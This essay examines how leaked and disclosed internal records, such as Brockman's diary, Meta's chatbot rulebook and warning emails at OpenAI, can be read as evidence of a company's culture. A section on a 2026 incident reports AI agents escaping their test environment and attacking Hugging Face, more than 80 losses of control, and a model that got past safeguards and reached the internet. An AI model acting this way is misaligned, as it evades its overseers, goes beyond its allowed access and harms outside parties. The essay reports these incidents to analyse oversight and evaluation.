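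On this reading, the most damaging line in the diary shows Brockman trying to avoid telling a lie. The adjoining text supports this reading well, but OpenAI chose those passages for its own defence, and they contain other lines that are harder to explain. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He predicted that if they went ahead without Musk, "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He was imagining a future quarrel, but "correctly" suggests he thought Musk would have a point. Later in the entry he wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

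Other records from those months show the founders telling Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. In September, Altman had written that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman had told Zilis that he would like to continue with it. A few days after the November entry, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit". Together, the records make it very likely that Brockman preferred a for-profit company while reassuring Musk about the nonprofit. They do not prove that the reassurances were false, because someone can prefer one arrangement and still be willing to continue with another.

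Later events give some support to each side. Three months after the entry, OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and it did not announce its for-profit subsidiary until March 2019. But in March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman sent Microsoft plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that he wondered "if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". Scott had no part in the founders' quarrel, so his surprise is better evidence than either side's account of what Musk was entitled to expect, though he was only guessing about what the donors knew. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018, and Musk did not reply.

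Musk's lawyers called Brockman as a witness on 4 May. He denied ever committing to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. He described the diary entries as deeply personal writing that he had never meant to publish, and said that seeing them used in the lawsuit was "very painful", according to Wang. The Decoder reports that he called money a "secondary consideration" after the mission, and comments that this is hard to reconcile with the entry about the billion dollars.

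Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion, so his explanations need support from other evidence. The lines next to the famous sentence give some support to his account of the commitment. His account of the money has less support, because in one of the September entries he listed only two things that Musk's terms would destroy, "our ability to choose" and then "the economics".

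The diary is famous, but it contains little evidence about safety culture. Brockman, one founder of a small research organization, worries in it about control, money and whether he was treating Musk decently. He barely mentions safety in the published entries, and nothing in them shows how OpenAI tested its models six years later. The entries do show that OpenAI's leaders could feel torn between a public mission and private gain, which would be a reason to look closely at later decisions.

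### Musk's own messages

OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's correspondence against him. One dispute was over notes of a call in September 2017. Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the longer version that OpenAI published, he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", and then names two kinds of for-profit company. The filing left out the words about moving away from non-profit status, which made his question look like a demand that OpenAI stay as it was. Musk also said in the same call that the nonprofit should continue in some form, which is closer to his case than OpenAI's commentary implies.

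The exhibits that Field lists give further support to OpenAI's version:

- In November 2015, before OpenAI existed, Musk thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit".
- In December 2016 he told associates at another of his companies that the nonprofit structure might have been a mistake, because "Sense of urgency is not as high."
- In September 2017 he wanted to get on with creating "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya". A proposed division of shares that month gave him 51.2 percent, and he expected to "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

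These messages are strong evidence against the claim that Musk donated on the understanding that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm. He testified that he did not object to a for-profit arm that served the nonprofit, and objected only when it took most of the value. The documents are consistent with that narrower position.

Even the court misattributed a quotation. In its January ruling, it wrote that Musk had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", referring to his car company. The exhibit shows that the words were written by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that Karpathy was right, so the court did describe Musk's opinion correctly. Likewise, the much-quoted phrase "keep info flowing", about information from OpenAI, came from Zilis, who was asking Musk whether she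 should do so. He answered, "Close and friendly."

The messages also complicate Musk's claim to have been the founder who cared about safety. In 2016 he complained that a nonprofit was too slow to catch Google, although he would have said that Google's lead was itself the danger. On the stand he agreed that any for-profit AI company, including xAI, creates a safety risk. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked if he knew what a safety card was, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. The term is an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's limits and safety tests. Musk's ignorance of it weakens him as a critic of OpenAI's safety work, but it isn't evidence that the work was good.

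### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was unanimous but advisory, according to DW, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Verge (2026) reports that the charitable trust claim and the request for restitution were both time-barred, and that the claim against Microsoft failed along with the charitable trust claim. Musk said he would appeal.

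The time limits were two or three years depending on the claim, so for a suit filed in August 2024 they reached back to August 2022 or August 2021. The most important documents on this question were ones Musk had received or written himself. Altman had sent him the subsidiary's draft terms in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020 Musk had posted that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." The jury rejected Musk's arguments that suspecting a theft is different from seeing one, and that the real breach came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

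The verdict depended on what Musk knew, and Brockman's private diary, the most famous document in the case, could reveal little about that. The jurors did not have to decide whether the diary showed an intention to deceive, whether Altman had misled his directors, or whether OpenAI had released a model without a proper review. Forkner's acquittal at least meant that prosecutors had failed to prove he lied. The Oakland verdict does even less to clear anyone, and it does not support Musk's account either.

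### New Mexico's case against Meta

In December 2023, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He alleged that its platforms exposed children to sexual exploitation and that the company had misled the public about how safe they were. Meta's chatbots later became part of the public debate too, through both press coverage and the lawsuit.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them.

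A rulebook is much better evidence about an organization than a chat between two employees, because its purpose is to tell many people what to do. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved this rulebook. Its worked examples therefore seem unlikely to have been simply a mistake, although some of those who approved it may not have read every page. The rules do not show how often chatbots behaved this way with children, and measuring that would require logs or tests.

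In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, the state's filings disclosed messages that Meta employees had written in early 2024 about chatbot companions. Safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots that played under-age characters. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state was cherry-picking, and that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users.

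Both descriptions can be accurate, since a chief executive can forbid explicit conversations with younger teenagers and also turn down parental controls. The messages about Zuckerberg have the same weakness as Sutskever's memo, because employees were passing on what they had heard he wanted. They are better evidence that safety staff raised the problem and felt they had lost the argument. That same month Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. The decision shows that such restrictions were feasible, but because a trial was approaching, it is weak evidence of how the company had weighed the risk two years earlier.

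In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The state's public nuisance claim was left to a judge. The verdict concerned Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about them, so it supports the state's wider accusation but does not settle how to read the chatbot messages.

### A rival, a state and a newspaper

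As a competitor, Musk had reason to publish OpenAI's embarrassing records even if his lawsuit failed. Two days before jury selection, he texted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that Musk drop all his claims against the individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The Next Web reports that the jury never saw the exchange, because settlement talks are inadmissible.

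But a rival's selection of documents is unusually easy to check when the target has money, lawyers and its own copy of the file. OpenAI published longer extracts from the diary while the first stories were still circulating, so readers could compare the two versions. Employees quoted in a lawsuit between other people seldom have the chance to respond this way. The larger gap in the evidence is on Musk's side, since the suit did not open xAI's safety records to comparison. In a separate case, OpenAI accuses xAI of telling staff to use messaging tools that automatically delete their contents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). If the allegation is true, much of the material for a comparison no longer exists.

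A state attorney general does not compete with Meta for customers, but he may gain votes by making the company look bad. New Mexico had to show that Meta's public statements differed from what the company knew, so the state's lawyers had a strong reason to look for warnings that managers had rejected, and no reason to file messages in which managers accepted a warning and changed a product. Meta could have produced those messages. Its complaint about cherry-picking would be stronger if it had answered with new documents, as OpenAI did, instead of mainly reinterpreting the state's.

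Reuters could not compel anyone to produce documents, and it wanted a story, so it led with the passages about children from a document of more than 200 pages. Selective quotation matters less here than it would for a chat, because a rule that permits something permits it whatever the other pages contain. The reporters could also ask Meta about the passages before publication. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and deleted the rules, which is stronger corroboration than either lawsuit obtained for its most quoted message.

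## OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack: leaked warnings, a disputed subpoena and inside evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, left the environment in which OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI that November. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

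Reporters obtained internal messages about the tests within three months, while OpenAI was preparing its next models. In most of the older cases, this took years. No court has tested the evidence yet.

### Emails that reporters saw

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

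Some of these statements are better supported than others. The reporters saw the employees' messages, so there is little doubt that the warning exists. But they paraphrased the executives' reply, so readers can't tell whether the executives dismissed the concern or explained why they thought the monitoring was good enough. The statement that nothing changed comes from the employees, and managers may have acted on the warning without telling them.

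The newspaper wrote that the warnings "were ignored", but it also reported that executives answered them and gave a reason, so it would be more accurate to say that they overruled the employees. That may be worse for OpenAI, because it means the executives had read the warnings.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, published the same day, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) called for the company's management to be replaced and predicted that in any lawsuit the headline would be "Exhibit One, shades of the Ford Pinto scandal". The comparison is a poor one because the Grimshaw jury reached its verdict without the Pinto memo in evidence, and the memo was about rollovers. The OpenAI emails are stronger evidence than the memo when judged by addressee, purpose and scope. The employees were trying to change the tests, they wrote to people who could do so, and their emails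 were about monitoring unreleased models.

The failure in July was also a failure of monitoring. OpenAI learned of a two-day attack from the victim, so it was not watching its agents closely enough, regardless of the tone of any email. This is good evidence that the employees were right to worry. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's culture, because it doesn't show why the executives went ahead or what they thought the risk was.

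Readers have not seen the full threads, so they don't know which tests the employees had in mind or whether the executives came back to the subject later. They also don't know how many other warnings staff sent that year, or how many of those led a manager to delay or redesign a test. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a fuller summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, partly fills this gap. It reports two employees as saying that colleagues had raised concerns about the security of model tests for months, and that managers either disregarded the concerns or acted very slowly. If accurate, this matters more than the emails because it describes a practice. But these may be the same two people who wrote the emails, and someone whose own warning failed may notice other failures more readily than successes.

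OpenAI's managers did act on staff concerns at least once, in September. The day before the Times published its report, the company said it was postponing the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The week before, it had paused training of its most powerful models after one got past new safeguards and reached the internet. But the whole industry was watching by then, so the postponement is weak evidence of how managers would have treated the same concerns in the spring.

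OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He accepted that the company needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its research and was strengthening protections around testing. In 杨's summary, he does not deny that the exchange with executives took place.

The Times also obtained a Slack message from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was regrettable they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. On its own, the remark looks like irritation with people who were trying to help. Stuckey later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers a $6,500 reward. The apology suggests that the irritation was real,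 but the payment suggests that OpenAI accepted the finding anyway. The flaw would have let an attacker read all of the staff's Slack conversations, so the security of OpenAI's internal records was part of the dispute.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne in November, described older complaints. Five people said staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. These complaints were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they don't confirm that anyone warned about escaping agents, but they support the same view of the company's priorities. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions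 showed its security programme was working. One source said that in August an executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Moving that many engineers is a large commitment and therefore better evidence than a statement, but it too came after the attack.

### A lawsuit about culture, without the internal messages

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. He also complained that OpenAI had responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". By the state's description, OpenAI had given it almost nothing that shows how its employees talked to each other about risk.

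The claim about culture has to rest mainly on what OpenAI did and what it told the public. The Canada Energy Regulator treats a gap between stated intent and actual behaviour as a sign of culture. California alleges such a gap between OpenAI's conduct and its public assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But a company's conduct can have several causes, and internal records are often the only way to determine which ones applied.

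The state's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, a phrase that covers two different problems. If engineers saw an alert and carried on because a deadline was close, that is evidence of production pressure. If nobody saw it because the monitoring software was poor, the fault may lie in technical skill or spending, and the engineers may have cared a great deal about safety. An alert log and the chats of the people on duty would probably show which happened.

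California also alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments with them. An ordinary reason for developers to do this is to learn what a model can do without restraints. The practice is reckless only if the test environment can't contain the model, and the attack is strong evidence that OpenAI's couldn't. To prove that managers knew about the weakness beforehand, or that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, the state will need documents or testimony from inside the company. The state's lawyers make their allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that they believe the allegations but lack first-hand knowledge.

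According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An admission that hurts the party making it is usually reliable, but the total alone doesn't show how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was. The count also depends on how carefully a company searches its old logs, and OpenAI had been finding past cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. The figure makes it hard to call the Hugging Face attack a freak event, but it can't show whether OpenAI's culture is better or worse than that of a company that hasn't counted its incidents.

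OpenAI's withholding of its emails is weak evidence that they are damning, as with Google's deleted chats. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, and he may be right, but companies also resist subpoenas because a demand is too broad, because lawyers took part in the discussions, or because a document describes a security hole that is still open. The lawsuit may bring some of the emails out, because the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, possibly including the full threads of the two employees' emails.

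In a statement to CNBC, quoted at length in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It took all these steps after the attack, so they don't answer a claim about the culture that led to it. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote the independent report, whose title gives its subject as the "behavior, reasoning and collaboration" of the agents. The report could establish what the software did, but not how executives had weighed the warnings.

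The company's other argument, that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", is stronger. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their systems had left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, according to 杨. If companies with different managers had the same kind of failure, the difficulty of containing powerful agents may explain more of it than any one company's habits. But the companies are all under pressure to release models quickly, so they could also share a poor safety culture. OpenAI had also had the largest number of worrying incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and longtime critic, blamed its weak controls and careless training, but added that its competitors were not much better.

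Bonta filed the complaint seven weeks after the Times described the emails, and his staff could have read the article. Until the state shows the basis for its claim about culture, the newspaper and the complaint should not count as two independent sources for that claim.

### What evaluators inside the companies may read and publish

Some AI companies have started to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators could in principle see what the Times and the state could not, including the rest of a thread and the warnings that managers acted on. But the terms of their access determine how much they see and how much of it the public can read.

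METR's earlier work depended on what companies chose to give it. When it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their best internal models, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes.

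The terms became more generous in the autumn, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

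It is less clear whether evaluators may read employees' messages. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, Anthropic wrote that evaluators can "follow the decisions" about its models, speak to employees and check that it keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The access described in both documents would cover a shared chat channel that most staff can open, but neither promises access to private correspondence. An ordinary employee can't read what two colleagues have written to an executive, so an evaluator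 with the same access could have sat in OpenAI's offices last spring without seeing the two warning emails, unless one of the senders mentioned them.

The first large product of the new access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. These sources suit a study of the pace of research, but fifteen interviews would be few for a study of culture, since the panel that examined Boeing's culture held more than 250.

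Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable when the subject is research speed. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning, which matters because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

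Anthropic cut nothing when it had a veto. It cut a great deal later, without one, probably because the later team had seen far more that was worth hiding. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since a company that shows evaluators nothing sensitive has nothing to redact.

METR's access allowed one comparison between private and public wording. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below two and judged that this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" the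 true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

Both versions give the same best guess, so the public statement was not false, but it left out doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private. This is modest evidence about candour. The comparison is fairer than most of its kind because it doesn't rely on a sentence pulled from a chat. But the private version was still a formal report that Anthropic could expect METR to read. It shows how Anthropic wrote for a trusted outsider, which may not be how its engineers write to each other.

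Evaluators also need to be willing to criticize the company that gives them access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of the company's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic does pay Accenture, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The worry that evaluators will be reluctant to criticize their clients has some basis, since the Grenfell inquiry thought that the laboratory that tested Celotex's insulation had grown too close to its clients.

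OpenAI's arrangements are newer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope limits what assessors examine, much as relevance limits what can be obtained in a lawsuit. If OpenAI and an assessor agree to study how a model behaves, the assessor will not look through executives' replies to staff, even if no rule forbids it.

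### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. The news came two days after the Times described the warning emails, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two events are connected.

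In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story about the company's models to the press. They wrote that they had not knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and that OpenAI was still making up its policies for the investigation as it went along. Korbak said separately that the company had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

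Wang's account is the easiest to check. She said that an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. She also said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. The request to IT and the message to the executive should both have left dated records. If OpenAI published them, with her permission, outsiders could check her account. Korbak's account is harder to check because it concerns a spoken reason, which leaves no record to publish.

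In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reports that staff say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled information. Both could be partly true, since managers may enforce a rule more strictly against people who annoy them. Nothing published so far shows which side is right.

The letter also complicates the Times's account. The three wrote that until the week of their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" at OpenAI, and that this was part of what made the company special. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer, though these three did want to defend a way of working that they feared the company was abandoning. Their praise doesn't contradict the two employees whose warnings failed, because staff can be free to object in an organization whose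 managers then do as they planned. Engineers at Thiokol were free to object for most of the evening before the Challenger launch. A survey that asked OpenAI's staff only whether they felt able to speak up might have produced excellent results without showing whether managers acted on what they heard.

According to Korbak and colleagues, the dismissals and the rumours about them made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. This account is second-hand and concerns speech and contact with outside experts more than writing, but it is a plausible account of how exposure could change a company's records. Some General Motors employees stopped taking notes because of a rumour about lawyers, and OpenAI's staff could likewise become more careful without knowing why the three lost their jobs. If they can't tell which message to an evaluator or a colleague might count as mishandling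 information, some of them will phone instead of writing.

Five people were willing to describe OpenAI's security lapses to Reuters a month after the dismissals, which is some evidence against a general silence. But at least some of Reuters' sources had already left the company, and talking to a reporter anonymously is different from putting a warning in an email under one's own name. A count of written safety concerns from before and after October would be better evidence than the letter or the leaks, provided it allowed for the slowdown in testing, which would reduce the number of concerns even if people were just as willing to raise them.

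Managers have reason to write more carefully too. OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo as well as a public statement, and whoever drafted the memo must have expected reporters to get hold of it. The company has also restricted access to its most sensitive work. It has a good security reason, since prosecutors in October charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But the restrictions also leave fewer people able to notice a problem in a file or show it to a newspaper.

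## Experiments on reading tone, and measuring culture from whole archives

Anyone who quotes "Alls we do is lie in here", from the Kingspan chat, has to decide how seriously the writer meant it. The cases can't show how often strangers judge this correctly, because few writers testify, and those who do have good reason to call a damning line a joke. Psychologists can measure how accurate strangers are by having people write messages, recording what they mean at the time, and asking others to guess the intended meaning.

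### Sarcasm by email and by voice

The best-known measurement comes from *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005). In one of its five experiments, 30 pairs of students took part. One student in each pair sent statements from a list to the other, by email or as a voice recording, on subjects such as campus food and the weather. The sender meant some statements seriously and others sarcastically, and the recipient had to say which were which.

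The senders expected recipients to get the tone right about 78 percent of the time in either medium. Recipients did so about three-quarters of the time for voice but only 56 percent of the time for email, where chance was 50 percent. They were even more overconfident than the senders, believing they had read about 90 percent of the messages correctly.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If readers recognize both tones equally well, a stranger will call a serious email serious 56 percent of the time and a sarcastic one serious 44 percent of the time, so the ratio is about 1.3. For voice it is about 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the stranger's opinion carried no information, so the opinion of someone who has only the typed sentence is very weak evidence of how it was meant.

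Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. Writers "hear" the tone they intend as they type, and forget that the reader can't. In one of the later experiments, senders who first read their statements aloud in the wrong tone became less overconfident. An investigator could do the same with a quoted line, reading it aloud as a boast and then as a complaint. This might show that the line allows more than one reading, though it wouldn't reveal which one the writer meant.

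### Friends, colleagues and outsiders

Forkner and his deputy at Boeing were friends, but this may be weaker evidence that they understood each other's jokes than most people would guess. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness leads people to overestimate how well they communicate. When their participants tried to convey a particular meaning with an ambiguous phrase, they overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger in which people were bad at judging the emotions in emails from both friends and strangers.

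These findings affect how much weight to give an author's testimony. If a witness says "my colleague knew I was joking", that is evidence of what the witness believed, but the colleague may have taken the message at face value and acted on it. The Grenfell inquiry avoided this problem with the email about letting a file gather dust by asking the recipients how they had understood it.

More recent work on real messages is more encouraging. Most earlier experiments used messages written for the experiment, so Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *I get u*, collected messages that people had already sent. In their first study, participants found a text in which a friend answered an invitation, and rated how positive it had seemed on a scale from 1 to 9. The friend then rated how positive it was meant to be. Across 171 pairs, senders' ratings averaged 7.39 and recipients' averaged 7.25. A second study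 did the same with emails from work or school, and the averages for 61 pairs were 6.92 for senders and 7.07 for recipients. In both studies, the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than half a point. Emoji, message length and how well the two people knew each other made no measurable difference.

Pollmann and Roos conclude that people interpret the tone of everyday messages correctly, but their averages show only that recipients don't tend to read messages as too harsh or too kind. If one person reads a message as two points too harsh and another reads a message as two points too kind, the errors cancel in the average. The correlation between the two ratings was modest, at 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails, although correlations tend to be low when nearly all the messages are friendly. Calculated from the published figures, the gap between the ratings of a single message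 had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for texts and 1.6 for emails, so differences of a point or two were common. These individual errors matter more than the average to someone interpreting one disputed message.

The email sample also leaned towards pleasant exchanges. Recipients submitted 361 emails with an average rating of 6.62, but those whose senders agreed to take part averaged 7.07. Senders of colder messages were apparently less willing to answer questions about them. Participants also rated how positive a message was, which is easier to judge than whether "I basically lied" is a confession.

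Another study suggests that investigators, as outsiders to an email exchange, can miss how negative a message seemed to its recipient. In The Conversation's *It's all too easy to be offended by an innocent work email*, the researchers describe asking 276 workers in New Zealand and Australia for an email that had conveyed or provoked a negative emotion. Outside observers then rated the same emails. According to the article, the recipients found them far more negative than the observers did, though Pollmann and Roos give the averages as 5.09 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about half a point. One email told all staff to work at least two Sundays a month, which looks neutral unless the reader knows that the recipient goes to church on Sundays.

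Missing context can therefore make a message look either worse or better than it was. An outsider may be shocked by banter that seemed ordinary in the office, or overlook a polite sentence that its recipient understood as a threat. Because the workers chose emails that had upset them, the study can't show which mistake is more common.

### From student experiments to investigations

Unlike a student classifying one sentence about campus food, investigators usually have the messages before and after the disputed one, can learn the jargon, and can sometimes question the author. The 56 percent figure therefore probably underestimates how accurate a careful inquiry would be, though it may be about right for a newspaper reader who sees one line in a headline.

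Other differences make the investigator's task harder. The students who sent messages were trying to make their partners understand them, whereas people joking with a friend at work aren't writing for an outsider and may rely on a remark made at lunch. Investigators also know that the aircraft crashed or the tower burned, so a sinister reading comes to mind more easily.

In an ordinary workplace most messages are serious, so a reader who takes everything literally will be right nearly all the time but will misread every joke. A joke about lying or dying is more likely to end up in a headline than a routine message about a meeting. A reader can therefore be accurate about email in general and still be poor at interpreting the lines that reporters and lawyers quote.

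Some of the apparent rudeness in a disclosed chat may come from typing. Pollmann and Roos cite earlier research in which people discussing a subject online stated their opinions more briefly and directly than they did face to face, with fewer softening phrases such as "I'm not sure". An engineer who types "this is wrong" might have said "I wonder if this is right" in a meeting. Comparing a chat with other people's chats would therefore be fairer than comparing it with how colleagues talk.

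### Indicators that need no questionnaire

Even a correct reading of one message doesn't show whether it was typical. Researchers with a large body of text can measure what is typical without having to determine the tone of each line. Reader and colleagues call a single measure taken from existing data an unobtrusive indicator of culture.

To find out how well such indicators work, the team searched for published studies of organizational culture and found 3,184 articles. Most of the empirical ones used surveys or interviews. Only 35 reported unobtrusive data, and these contained 135 indicators from 16 kinds of source. Seven articles used annual reports, the most common source, and only two used employees' emails. Some indicators counted words, such as mentions of innovation in a company's annual report. Others were based on practices, such as how a company rewarded its executives.

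Two psychologists then judged whether each of the 135 indicators measured values that a group shared, and they rejected 54. They rejected the number of lawsuits over labour disputes, for example, because it is unclear whether the count reflects the managers' values or the plaintiffs'. The team looked for evidence that each of the remaining 81 indicators was measured soundly and was related to an independent outcome.

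| Rating | Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Sound measurement and a link to an outcome | 12 |
| Promising | One of the two | 52 |
| Low | Neither | 17 |
| None | Does not measure shared values | 54 |

Integrity is probably the category closest to safety, but none of the 38 indicators of integrity alone earned the top rating, and the psychologists rejected 22 of them. No article in the review used a model of safety culture. The outcomes in the better studies were mostly profits, share values and careers, so the review gives little reason to think any of these measures could predict an accident.

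Reader and colleagues also point out that counting words does not show why people used them. Employees may write about ethics in an online review because their company behaves well or because it commits fraud, and managers may mention adaptability in an annual report because the company lacks it. A search of Boeing's files for the word "safety" would have the same problem, since the word appears in reassurances as well as warnings.

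In a later test, *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture* (Reader and Gillespie, 2023) applied 83 indicators to 312 large European companies. The data came from seven types of source, including employees' online reviews and the calls in which executives discuss results with investors. The indicators were meant to measure eight dimensions of culture, including governance and integrity. They distinguished between companies and between industries, but only customer focus was associated with the chosen outcome, a measure of return on capital, and statistical analysis did not support the eight dimensions.

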